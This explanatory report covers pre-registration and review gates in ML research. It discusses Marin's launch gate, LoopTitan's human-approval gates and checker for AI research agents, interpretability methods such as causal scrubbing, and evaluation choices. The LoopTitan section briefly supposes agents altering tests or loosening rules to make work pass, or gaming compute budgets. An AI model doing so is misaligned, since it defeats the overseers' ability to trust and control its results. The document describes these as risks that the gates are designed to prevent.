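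At Marin, each experiment should also be in a single file that starts every job and takes almost no settings at launch. Otherwise, a researcher could enter a different learning rate at launch and run an experiment the reviewers hadn't approved.

This gate has stricter requirements for code and cost than for hypotheses. Marin's own example of a prediction is that "optimizer A will be faster", which has no threshold and no control. A researcher may also enter only a goal, such as finding out which of three optimizers is fastest, and no result can refute a goal. Under the guidelines, reviewers are supposed to look at the code and the sanity check, but they aren't asked to assess the prediction.

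The gate also depends on people choosing to follow it. Marin's developer instructions explain how to submit a job to the shared cluster with a single command, and they don't mention any check that the experiment was approved. Relying on people to follow the rule may be enough for a lab with ten full-time staff who all work in the open, but it is weaker than a scheduler that refuses unapproved jobs.

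An outsider can't easily tell how often Marin's reviewers stop an experiment, because Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists only experiments with at least one run or report. A proposal rejected in review would not appear. Marin does publish unremarkable results. For example, it tried adding reformatted Wikipedia pages, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts in the last phase of training, and recorded no major improvement over the control for any of them.

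### What a small run can catch

A sanity check catches code that crashes or a metric that comes out as nonsense. It is too short to reveal rare faults. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes one that Marin found while preparing a model with 535 billion parameters. In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, an error in a calculation split across several GPUs made the parameters of the model's output layer collapse. The chance that a sanity check of 100 steps would have met this fault is about

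0.1 × 100/10,000 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Marin found it because the team used the new machines as much as possible in the month before launch and looked through many plots by eye, without searching for anything in particular.

Another fault, in one way of training the model's input layer, appeared only when the team raised that layer's learning rate 20% above the planned value. The largest spike in the gradient (which determines how training changes the parameters) then grew from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. The test used roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute of either of Marin's two previous large runs. Reviewers can ask for this kind of test before any large run, because it shows how close the plan is to failing.

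Marin had prepared much less for an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team launched it without tuning its settings, on spare chips that the team could lose at any moment. The team reused the training data and schedule that had worked well for a model a quarter of the size. According to Marin's retrospective, the training loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to change the architecture mid-run. It later discovered that the data contained questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and that its shuffling method was faulty.

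A sanity check would not have revealed the instability. But a reviewer could have asked for a search of the data for benchmark questions and a test of the shuffling before launch, since neither requires training. Reviewers who see only the code and the output of a small run may not think of these checks, and a standing list of earlier failures would help them more than a longer sanity check.

### LoopTitan's four gates

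In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied "looped" language models, which pass a text through their middle layers two or more times instead of once. Other researchers had reported that looping improves a model without adding parameters or compute, but they had usually also made the looped models deeper and narrower and changed other settings. Tian and colleagues built comparison models with all of these changes except the looping, and found that looping contributed almost nothing.

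Researchers and AI agents worked together and recorded 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, or more than 13 runs a day. Reviewing each run separately would have taken much of the researchers' time. Instead, the researchers wrote or approved a specification ("spec") for each study, and agents could launch runs that fitted it.

A spec names the models to compare and the only ways they may differ. It lists the settings that every run shares, with a reason for each, and the settings that may vary, with a rule for each. It also sets the criteria for an answer and a budget in GPU-hours. In 11 of the 12 studies, the team registered predictions before it had results.

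The researchers kept four decisions for themselves, although they could delegate them:

| Gate | What needs the researchers' approval | What an agent may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed work | Starting a study, or changing what it compares, holds fixed or lets vary | Work within the approved spec |
| Merging code | Adding a change to the shared code | Merge if the issue delegates this, the newest review passes the latest version, and no protected file changes |
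| Exceeding the budget | Launching runs that would take the study over its GPU-hours | Launch runs that fit the spec and the budget |
| Concluding a study | Deciding that the study is finished and what its answer is | Present evidence and a recommendation |

The protected files cover model configurations, data, evaluation and the rules themselves. Without this protection, an agent that could not get a comparison to work might change the test or loosen the rule that blocked it. Failed runs count toward the budget, so an agent can't get more compute by declaring a run a failure.

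Between the gates, agents wrote the code, reviewed one another's changes and ran the experiments. Sometimes an agent found that it couldn't carry out the spec, for example because a setting that should stay fixed couldn't be reached without changing the comparison. It then had to stop and return the question to the researchers with the evidence, at most three options and a recommendation.

Other rules prevent anyone from selecting results during the study. Agents may not stop a run to save budget, and they may repeat one only if the infrastructure fails, not because the result looks wrong. The public record includes 31 failed or killed runs.

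### Checking what actually ran

An approved plan is of little use if the run departs from it unnoticed. Before a run enters the GPU queue, LoopTitan records the code version, the full configuration, and hashes of the data and the software environment. Nobody can change the run's parameters afterwards.

A program called the checker compares these records with the spec. It uses only the runs' records, never an agent's account of what it ran. The checker flags any difference between runs that the spec does not declare, and any fixed setting that a run did not match or did not record. It also flags runs that match no model in the spec or more than one, and models that have no run. It examines all of a study's runs together, because two runs can each look reasonable and still differ in a way that ruins the comparison.

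Agents use the checker twice. Before requesting GPUs, they generate the configurations on an ordinary processor and check them. They check again once the launched runs have recorded their settings, and must stop any run that breaks a fixed setting or doesn't correspond to exactly one model. They report any undeclared difference to the researchers, first stopping the affected runs if it could harm the results. The checker cannot stop a run itself, so this part still relies on agents following their instructions.

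Another program calculates each model's stored parameters, training compute and memory use before training. The researchers accepted two models as matched only if they were within 5% of each other on all three measures. In one recorded search, 12 of 17,850 possible model shapes met this condition, and a human reviewer could not have found them by reading proposals.

### A study that passed its gates

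One of the 12 studies was designed to measure how much of the reported gain comes from making a model deeper and narrower. The team published the spec and four predictions at 10:28 UTC on 3 November 2026. By 13:42 the researchers had approved the eight configurations, and the agents had launched all eight runs and checked them against the spec. All eight runs finished, using 315 of the 640 budgeted GPU-hours, and the checker found no deviation.

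Two of the four predictions concerned residual scaling, a setting that halves what certain layers add to the model's running computation. Tian and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to changing how the optimizer treats those layers, mainly by giving them a lower learning rate and smaller starting values. They then registered three more predictions about these two changes, after seeing the study's first results but before seeing any from the runs that would test the new predictions.

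The table shows what happened to all five. The numbers are changes in test loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, and one unit is about 0.1% of the standard model's loss. AdamW and Muon are two optimizers. The noise limit is two standard errors of the difference.

| Prediction | Result with one seed | Verdict as registered | Result with all available seeds | Noise limit |
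|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AdamW, scaling lowers the loss by more than 2 | 4.0 lower | Held | 1.4 lower | 2.1 |
| Scaling is the largest of four steps under AdamW, and its gain is at least 3 smaller under Muon | Second largest; gain 3.01 smaller | Held in part | Gain 2.7 smaller | 2.6 |
| Under AdamW, the learning-rate part alone lowers the loss by at least 2 and stays within 2 of full scaling | 2.9 lower; 1.2 from full scaling | Held | 0.8 lower | 3.0 |
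| Under AdamW, the starting-value part alone changes the loss by no more than 2 | 2.3 lower | Failed | 0.3 lower | 3.0 |
| Under Muon, each part alone changes the loss by no more than 2 | 1.0 higher; 0.9 lower | Held | 1.4 higher; 0.4 lower | 1.4 |

Three predictions held under the registered rules, one held in part and one failed. The gain of 4.0 was twice its threshold, but the average over three seeds was 1.4, which is within noise. The other two seeds must therefore have averaged a gain of only about 0.1.

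The failed prediction is just as doubtful. The registered threshold allowed a change of up to 2, and the team measured 2.3. But comparing the same run with the average of three runs of the standard model reduces the change to 0.3, so the prediction probably failed because of noise.

The thresholds came from the seed spread of an earlier code base with a different configuration. When Tian and colleagues later measured the spread of the current code, the standard deviation under AdamW was 1.31. With one run of each model, two standard errors of the difference are

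2 × √(1.31² + 1.31²) ≈ 3.7.

A threshold of 2 is far below this. If scaling had no effect and the noise followed a normal distribution, a comparison with one seed would still show a gain of more than 2 about one time in seven. Raising the threshold to 3.7 would have made these false alarms much rarer, but the gain of 4.0 would still have passed, so the design needed more seeds as well as a better threshold.

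A reviewer could have discovered this by asking where the 2 came from, then requesting a few repeated runs of the standard model on the current code. The formula used earlier for the Kubernetes study gives the number of runs needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of 2:

n = 2 × (3.24 × 1.31 / 2)² ≈ 9 runs per model.

The study used about 39 GPU-hours per run, so 18 runs would have taken around 710 GPU-hours, more than its whole budget. Three seeds per model would have fit within the budget, because the four extra runs would have taken about 160 of the 325 GPU-hours left over. However, a design of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 3.5 or more. The reviewer could have offered the researchers a choice between a larger budget and a less ambitious claim.

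Registration stopped Tian and colleagues from moving their threshold after seeing the results, and it preserved the evidence that the threshold was badly set, but it does not repair a bad threshold. They published both verdicts and based the paper's conclusions on the measured spread, although only nine of their models have more than one seed.

To guard against relying on a single run, Marin instructs its AI research agents, in a document called *run-research*, to label each major claim according to its evidence. A claim based on one run is "exploratory", even if the researcher predicted it. A claim becomes "replicated" when repeated runs agree, and "stable" when it holds across the relevant seeds, model shapes and hardware. Under these labels, the gain of 4.0 would have stayed exploratory until the other seeds had run.

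### Who decides, and what they can judge

Marin's reviewers are peers who know the code, so they are well placed to notice a bug, an implausible cost estimate or a missing baseline. But they see one pull request at a time and can't easily tell whether another experiment would be a better use of the machines. They also have limited time. Marin refuses changes that an outside contributor's AI agent produced in one attempt, because reviewing them takes the lab more effort than producing them took the contributor.

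The person leading a project can weigh an experiment against everything else that needs the machines. Dial, who led the design of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a December deadline. The schedule allowed about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Every week the team asked whether spending another week on training efficiency would produce a better model by December than launching immediately. The team also favoured designs close to those of two earlier runs, both of which finished within 1% of their target loss. An unfamiliar design would have lacked that evidence of stability, so it needed a larger expected advantage.

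But a lead often has a stake in the plan. In LoopTitan, the researchers who posed the questions also wrote or approved the specs and decided when a study was complete. Their gates kept the agents within the plan, but nobody outside the team had to review it. An independent reviewer might have questioned the threshold of 2, although one who didn't know the code base had changed could also have missed the problem.

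Outside funders and allocation committees usually decide much earlier. Marin's first model ran on 512 chip cores from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to the company's AI chips. A grant from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation now supports the lab's computing for a year and made the 535-billion-parameter run possible. Hall calls the grant "a pretty extraordinary bet to place on a ten-person open lab" and describes no review of hypotheses for either award.

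When a funder commits a year of compute, most of the hypotheses it will fund haven't been written yet. The funder can judge the team's record, broad aims and ability to use the machines, but not decision rules that don't exist yet. Vaccaro's proposal that funders require preregistration would therefore have to apply after the award. For example, a funder could release the compute in stages and ask for a registered plan before each large run, or require the lab to operate its own review gate and publish the decisions.

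### Carrying the gates over to interpretability and evaluation

LoopTitan's rule that a spec must list every permitted difference between models suits interpretability well. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes an experiment at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mayner wanted to group small pieces of a network's parameters into mechanisms, sets of pieces that do one job together. He varied only the measure of similarity used for grouping. He registered one measure as the primary method and predicted that it would recover known mechanisms better than a rival, but the rival did better. A checker could confirm from the run records of such an experiment that only the measure of similarity differed.

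Marin's sanity check needs more adaptation. A very small language model may be unable to tell true statements from false ones, so running the truth-direction experiment from the previous section on one would test the code but not the method. The researcher could instead create artificial activations, insert a known direction, and confirm that her code finds it and that removing it changes the readings as expected. Both tests take seconds on an ordinary computer, and a reviewer can check the results against the known answer.

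The truth-direction test uses less than one GPU-hour, and a team may run dozens of variants in a week. Reviewing each one would cost more in staff time than the compute is worth. Work like this should instead get one approval for the whole study and a total budget that includes failed runs, as in LoopTitan's arrangement.

Vaccaro points out that extra configurations use little compute, so in many evaluations even a total budget in GPU-hours would rarely stop a researcher from trying hundreds of combinations of prompt, model and scoring method. The gate therefore has to control something scarcer. A colleague could, for example, keep the final test questions and release them only after approving the prompts, the judge and the decision rule. The colleague would also log each release, so that a researcher could not present a second attempt as the first.

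*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent attempt to reproduce a published model, describes further checks that evaluators could borrow. The researchers could do only four training runs, and they put four gates before each launch. In one, they made a fresh copy of the saved code and confirmed that it contained everything the run needed. In another, they compared every setting with the original source and ran a short training loop on an ordinary processor. They also had to write down, before launch, which conclusions each possible outcome would and would not justify. Evaluators can use this last requirement unchanged, even when they aren't training a model.

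The authors also registered one experiment in full, including the exact list of test episodes. The registered effect did not hold in a later analysis of other saved versions of the model. As with LoopTitan's single seed, the plan fixed the test in advance but covered too few cases to support a general claim.

More of the gate failures they investigated came from defects in the gates than in the runs. They considered these false alarms useful because each exposed a mistaken assumption. A defect that lets everything through is more dangerous because it causes no alarm. Lu writes that such a gate "differs from no gate only because users trust it". A team can test for this defect by submitting a plan with a deliberate fault, such as a missing decision rule or a setting that the spec forbids, and checking whether the gate blocks it.

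## Pre-registration in interpretability research

A gate can confirm that a run matches its plan, but many interpretability experiments take little compute to run and are hard to interpret. Researchers can alter and measure a model's many parts in so many ways that they can usually find a pattern to fit a plausible explanation.

### Why explanations are easy to fit afterwards

GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers still study, has 144 attention heads. Suppose a researcher ablates each head in turn and tests whether the model gets worse at some task, with a 5% false-positive rate per test. If none of the heads matters, about seven will appear to matter by chance. Testing every pair of heads as well would add 10,296 tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the statistics of very large data sets, proposes that statisticians develop corrections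 for this kind of screening. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

She must also decide whether to ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a different text. Then she needs a metric, which could be logits (the raw scores a model gives possible answers) or the probabilities the model converts them into. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components rank as most important.

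An invented example with two heads and two prompts shows how this happens. The table gives the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

| Head ablated | Gap on prompt 1 | Gap on prompt 2 | Average fall in the gap | Average fall in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 → 3 | stays at 1 | 2 | 2 points |
| B | stays at 7 | 1 → −1 | 1 | 23 points |

Head A matters twice as much as head B when measured by the logit gap, but B matters ten times as much as A when measured by probability. The results differ because the model is so confident on prompt 1 that a large fall in the logit gap barely changes the probability of its answer. Either metric is defensible, so a researcher who sees both results can choose the one that supports her hypothesis.

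Even if an explanation scores perfectly, others may score just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits, or subsets of a network's components, could each reproduce the network's behaviour without error, and that several algorithms could each match the same internal computation perfectly. Registration fixes which explanation the researcher tests, but it doesn't show whether others would also have passed.

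### Two explanations of the same network

Lan and colleagues' main example is a disagreement about small networks that learn to combine permutations. The network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five cards and has to name the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and combine them by multiplying the matrices. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), but concluded that the network sorts the reorderings into families called cosets, such as all those that put a particular card first. Both papers passed peer review.

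*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then identified a structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, much as the reorderings rearrange cards, and this connects the two explanations.

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation more strictly by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation describes the network badly, the guarantee is low. For networks trained on five objects, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Their own explanation may still be incomplete for the other 55%.

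Registration might have shortened this dispute. Each team could have recorded its prediction for a measurement where the two explanations imply different results, and a guaranteed accuracy would have been a good decision rule. But Wu and colleagues needed exploratory work to find the structure, and nobody could have registered a prediction about it before then.

Most of the measures Lan and colleagues propose apply after an experiment has run. They want a platform where researchers can post criticisms, failed replications and partial results at any time, and develop shared guidelines from them. Software would track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, and alert readers when an assumption proved false. Auditors could ask whether the researchers had preregistered a hypothesis, but nobody would have to approve an experiment before it ran. The platform would depend on volunteers, whom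 Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and a critic of the field, sorts interpretability work into five tiers of rigour:

| Tier | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Look at results and assert an interpretation |
| 2. Basic science | Derive a prediction from the interpretation, usually a simple one, and confirm it |
| 3. Toy demonstrations | Perform a useful kind of task in a simplified or hand-picked setting |
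| 4. Useful engineering | Perform a practical task at least as well as other machine learning methods can |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable |

Pre-registration helps most in moving research from pontification to basic science, because it proves that the prediction came before the result, though it doesn't make the prediction interesting. Useful engineering also requires a fair comparison with other methods. A plan can specify that comparison, but researchers often leave it out.

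### Causal scrubbing

Before researchers can register an interpretation, they have to state it precisely. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety organisation in 2022, was an early attempt to define what that requires. A hypothesis has three parts:

- a diagram of the model's actual computation
- a simpler diagram of the steps that the researcher thinks matter
- a mapping that assigns each of those steps to a part of the model

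The hypothesis implies that any part of the model without an assigned step does not matter for the behaviour.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the answers and part C is irrelevant. If she is right, A gives the same answer for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because both begin with a number above 3. The software can therefore replace A's activation on one of these inputs with its activation on the other, but not with its activation on (2, 6, 7), which begins with a number below 3. It can replace C's activation with one from any input.

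The software makes all these replacements together, working back from the output and drawing new random inputs as it goes. If the hypothesis is correct, the replacements should barely change the model's performance. Redwood Research chose activations from other inputs over zeros or averages, which can put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. The model might then fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

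The score is the share of performance that survives:

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned. If these are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the hypothesis recovers 70%.

Redwood Research tested a small model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. One hypothesis named the three attention heads that pass on the important information and explained how two of them work, and it recovered 88%. Another explained only the third head and recovered 84%. A third, which explained all three heads, recovered 72%. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, each of which could expose a mistake. A plan therefore needs to set the level of detail along with the passing score, or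 a researcher could pass by making her claim vaguer.

The team also studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. For example, after reading "Harry Potter" once, it predicts "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". The first hypothesis recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised it to allow comparisons of three consecutive tokens instead of one, include more paths for information and treat three heads as special cases. This version recovered 86%.

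This work was exploratory, and the post recommends using the method that way, to guide improvements to a hypothesis. To confirm the final version, a researcher would have to freeze it, set a passing score and test it on text not used in the revisions.

That passing score is hard to set. A few months after publication, one of the authors commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but the lower scores could have meant that an explanation was nearly right or practically useless. The author suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Researchers can register a clear threshold for that kind of test.

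Some false hypotheses also pass. Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, a problem that also arose with truth and familiarity in the earlier truth-direction example. Later tests on small artificial programs revealed another problem, called cancellation. For example, suppose a program should add up a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis says that the program ignores it. When causal scrubbing replaces the last number at random, the error becomes 0 in a quarter of cases, becomes 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking the errors case by case would reveal the mistake, so a plan should require that as well as the average.

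For causal scrubbing, Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent make the hypothesis more specific wherever this would lower its score most. A reviewer could do this on a small pilot run before the researcher spends more compute. This would be worthwhile because the compute needed for causal scrubbing can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each intervention in experiments of this kind as a random draw and estimates the average score with error bounds that stay valid if the researcher checks the results during the run. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, the data did not support some apparent differences between methods. Scores also depended on how the researchers drew the interventions, so a plan should specify that too.

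Few researchers took up causal scrubbing. One of its authors later said this was probably partly because the method is somewhat annoying to program and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to use it. The poor scores also helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) makes registration part of the test. Its pipeline has three stages, called Predict, Intervene and Validate. The example is a mechanism in Elman networks, which are simple neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. The claim concerns parts of the state that do not vary with the input.

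In the prediction stage, a researcher derives a testable criterion from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and then applies it to models she has not examined. On 300 fresh models, Bugaud's criterion had an AUROC of 0.97. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct, and it found 92.0% of the positive cases.

Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Reporting the failures matters because, if all 15 hypotheses were false, each threshold let through 5% of false hypotheses, and the tests were independent, at least two would still pass about 17% of the time. The two that passed therefore need other kinds of evidence.

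The intervention stage provides causal evidence. The researcher edits the model's weights or fixes an activation's value, and does the same to suitable controls. She also varies the intervention's strength, since a stronger disturbance of a real cause should usually have a larger effect. She reports the effect's size and any other explanation for it. In Bugaud's experiment, all 393 controlled edits of the proposed mechanism caused the expected break.

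Validation tests whether the claim holds outside the conditions in which the researcher developed it, with every setting frozen. Bugaud tested the claim at 12.5 times the original scale, and it held in all 160 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/160) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. Bugaud also gives guidelines for the sample size of each stage.

These are strong results for one mechanism in one simple kind of network. The pipeline is meant for claims about populations of models, and nobody can train 300 new copies of a leading language model to test an idea about it. A researcher studying a single large model could hold back tasks or prompts instead, but passing that test would support a claim about that model only. A lab could also make each stage conditional on the one before, for example by releasing compute for the interventions only if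 the blind prediction has met its threshold.

### Looking for a sum that the model does not write

Three studies from late 2026 show what pre-registration can do in ordinary interpretability research. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Merin, 2026) examines whether a language model computes intermediate values that it does not write down. In one test problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. A model that answers 47 may have first computed 60. Much of the study concerns Ouro-1.4B, a looped model like those in the LoopTitan project. It uses up to four loops.

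Merin labels every analysis by its status. "Pre-registered" and "pilot" have their usual meanings. "Rule before running" means that Merin thought of the analysis after seeing other results, but wrote down how to interpret it before seeing what it found. "Exploratory" analyses had a decision rule in the code but no frozen plan, so the label is narrower than in most research. The table gives some of the registered outcomes.

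| Analysis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from one loop to four, on published mathematics problems | 16.5 points | Passed |
| The same gain on problems with new names and numbers | 6.4 points; the bar was 8.25 | Unclear |
| Reading an intermediate value just before the answer | The probe failed its sanity check | Unscorable |
| First study of the unwritten sum | 0.118; the bar was 0.15 | Unclear |
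| Second study of the unwritten sum | Passed a bar of 0.025 on word problems | Passed on word problems, failed on bare addition |

The gain was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 10.0. The whole interval is above zero, so without a pre-registered threshold Merin could have reported that the improvement carried over to new problems. But the threshold was half of the original gain, which falls within the interval, so "unclear" is a fair description of the result.

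The test that couldn't be scored may have been the most useful. It used a probe to look for an intermediate value at the last token of the prompt. As a sanity check, the probe also had to read the last digit of the largest number in the question. Its accuracy was 40.8%, exactly the same as always guessing the most common digit. Since the probe couldn't read a number printed in the question, failing to find the intermediate value wouldn't have shown that the value was absent.

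Merin then used sets of ten questions that differed only in one digit. After Merin subtracted each set's average activation, a probe read the digit with 92% to 97% accuracy in Ouro-1.4B, compared with 15% to 23% for a standard probe. The digit was present even though the standard probe usually missed it, so other studies that rely on a failed probe may have missed values in the same way.

The last two rows of the table show that registration doesn't stop researchers from lowering a threshold for the next study after one misses it. Merin set the threshold of 0.025 after the first study had missed 0.15, and the second study would have missed 0.15 too. Each plan preceded its study's results, but readers should give the second study's pass less weight, which they can do because Merin discloses when each threshold was set.

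### A registered pass on a faulty metric

Merin's third study of the sum used pairs of problems that differed only in whether the first step was addition or subtraction. If the model computes the intermediate value, a probe should read the sum better in addition problems and the difference better in subtraction problems. The registered score was 0.157, and the study passed.

Later, Merin tried the same metric on a case where the answer was known. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was about to write a value it had computed from two numbers, so the metric should have detected it. The metric scored 0.017 and failed, seemingly because probes could already read arbitrary combinations of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the real one could not stand out. Artificial data with no computed sum could also score as high as 0.14.

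Pre-registration did not protect the study from this, because a plan can commit researchers to a metric that does not measure the mechanism. A positive control, which tests a case where the effect is known to be present, exposed the problem. Running that control first would have been better, and a reviewer could have asked for it.

Merin designed a new metric and froze it before testing it on two fresh controls, both of which it passed. The original finding survived, but the effect was small. On addition problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in the activations and the difference explained 0.4%. The new metric also gave positive results in small models at positions where the value was present but had no effect on the answer, so it can show that a value is present but not that the model uses it. When Merin replaced the part of Ouro's activations associated with the sum,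 the answer changed as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. These results do not settle whether Ouro uses the sum.

There is no record of anyone outside the project approving these plans. Merin, an independent researcher, froze them in a private repository. Most were also on GitHub before their runs, but the plans for the two accuracy checks (the gains of 16.5 and 6.4 points) were not, so readers have less evidence of when Merin wrote them.

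Comments on drafts did influence some later studies. For example, Merin tested whether Qwen2.5-7B carries an intermediate value forward through the five tokens before the answer position. Replacing the model's whole state at those tokens with its state from another problem had the predicted effect in at most 0.3% of pairs, so the verdict was "not held". A reviewer pointed out that the test could not detect a finished answer being carried forward, because the two problems in each pair had the same answer. Merin registered another study using pairs with different answers, and the replacement changed the answer in about 8% of them. This fell between the registered limits of 2% and 10%, so the verdict was "unclear". If the reviewer had seen the plan before the first run, Merin could have included both kinds of pair in that study.

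### Scores that do not depend on the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined another metric that can mislead. Researchers often use a small network called a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A language model writes an explanation of each feature. Another model reads the explanation and some snippets of text with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. Researchers use the accuracy of these judgments to compare explanations and autoencoders.

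The study found a flaw in how one widely used tool had built these tests. In runs on GPT-2 small, snippets that did not activate the feature carried 3.6 marks on average, while those that did carried 1.9. A rule that was told how many marks the non-activating snippets had, and only counted marks, reached an accuracy of 0.969. The language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. (Guessing would give 0.5, because the measure gives equal weight to both kinds of snippet.)

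Another rule, which needed no inside information, was to answer "yes" to every snippet with fewer marks than the largest number in its test. It scored 0.905, but the author had found it after looking at the data, so the score could have been partly luck. The author then froze the rule and registered a test on 500 new features, which confirmed the finding. The rule scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models.

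On 27 runs with another model, Gemma, the rule led by 0.044, but the interval ran from −0.134 to 0.171. The paper calls this "not resolved", although a lead in the same direction could easily have been described as a replication.

A separate registered test compared scores on the tool's stored snippets with scores on snippets cut at random positions, to check whether flaws of this kind change which features score best. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, and the test did not show that the flaw had reordered the features. That result doesn't prove that published rankings are correct. The success of the counting rule also doesn't prove that language models count marks, and the two models the author checked did not appear to.

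The author proposes a condition that other researchers could add to their plans. A score would count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation, and stops beating them all when the explanation is swapped for another feature's. On the snippets cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right explanation, and 0.013 when given a wrong one.

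### Predictions that failed on trained networks

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied whether increasingly capable models come to represent the world in the same way. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they used different metrics. One common metric uses a set of captioned images. For each image, it takes the ten most similar images according to a vision model and counts how many of their captions are also among the ten most similar to that image's caption according to a language model.

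With a fixed number of neighbours, this metric becomes stricter as the set grows. An image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% in a set of 1,000 but the closest 0.01% in a set of 100,000, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. An earlier study found that the overlap collapsed on larger sets and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale. In a preregistered test with models that represent whole sentences, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set. They found the same with features from the last layer of vision models, but label that result exploratory.

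The choice of which layers to compare could also reverse a result. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, one measure of similarity to vision models rose with model size, with a trend of 0.68. After Shi and colleagues corrected the highest score across all pairs of layers for chance, the trend became −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers across language models of different sizes, the trend kept its sign. A plan that named only the similarity measure would have left the choice of layers open.

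The team also proved two theorems about when separately trained models should agree. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in simplified models that satisfy the theorems' assumptions. The paper also reports that results from trained networks that don't satisfy those assumptions contradicted several of the predictions.

Success in the simplified models was a weaker test of the theory because the mathematics already implied much of it. Results from the trained networks are better evidence of how far the theory extends. These networks violate the theorems' assumptions, so their results don't refute the theorems, but the theory would be untestable if researchers excluded every network that contradicted it. Researchers should therefore register which networks they expect a theory to cover and which failures would make them narrow it.

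### Who checks the plan

It is unclear whether anyone outside the teams approved the plans for the studies of explanation scores and shared representations. Researchers in this field commonly freeze a plan without outside approval. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, used a separate frozen plan for each model. Each plan fixed the layers to test, the method for finding a direction, and six predictions with a numerical threshold for each. The authors tested each prediction once on held-out data and reported the misses.

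*When Does Correction Become Repair* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, came closer to requiring approval before an experiment. Before the formal run, an automatic check compared the model, software versions, settings and order of the conditions with the frozen plan, without opening the sealed test data. Such a check can catch a changed file or a wrong setting, but not a metric that measures the wrong thing. A reviewer who knows the subject could ask for a positive control, a test for which rival explanations predict different results, or a limit on what the theory covers.

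The reviewer could also ask how much data an answer would require. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a pilot run can predict this amount for a claim about a mechanism, so researchers can register the claim together with its data budget. Some claims need far more data than others. Across a population of models, the share of claims that remain undecided falls only as the inverse square root of the data budget, so halving that share takes four times as much data.

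## Pre-registration in model evaluation

A researcher often needs only an account with the company that runs a model to study its behaviour, whereas studying its internals requires access to its weights. Extra variants are so cheap to run that some economists see little point in registration. Many of the choices that affect the result look like technical details, so a plan that names only the hypothesis and the benchmark leaves most of those choices open.

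### The choices and how they multiply

Vaccaro lists 31 ways to steer an experiment on AI agents towards a desired result. The table covers seven choices that arise in many evaluations, with invented but typical options for each.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Three dated releases of the same model | 3 |
| Prompt | Five wordings of the same instruction | 5 |
| Sampling settings | A temperature (which controls how random the output is) of 0, 0.7 or 1 | 3 |
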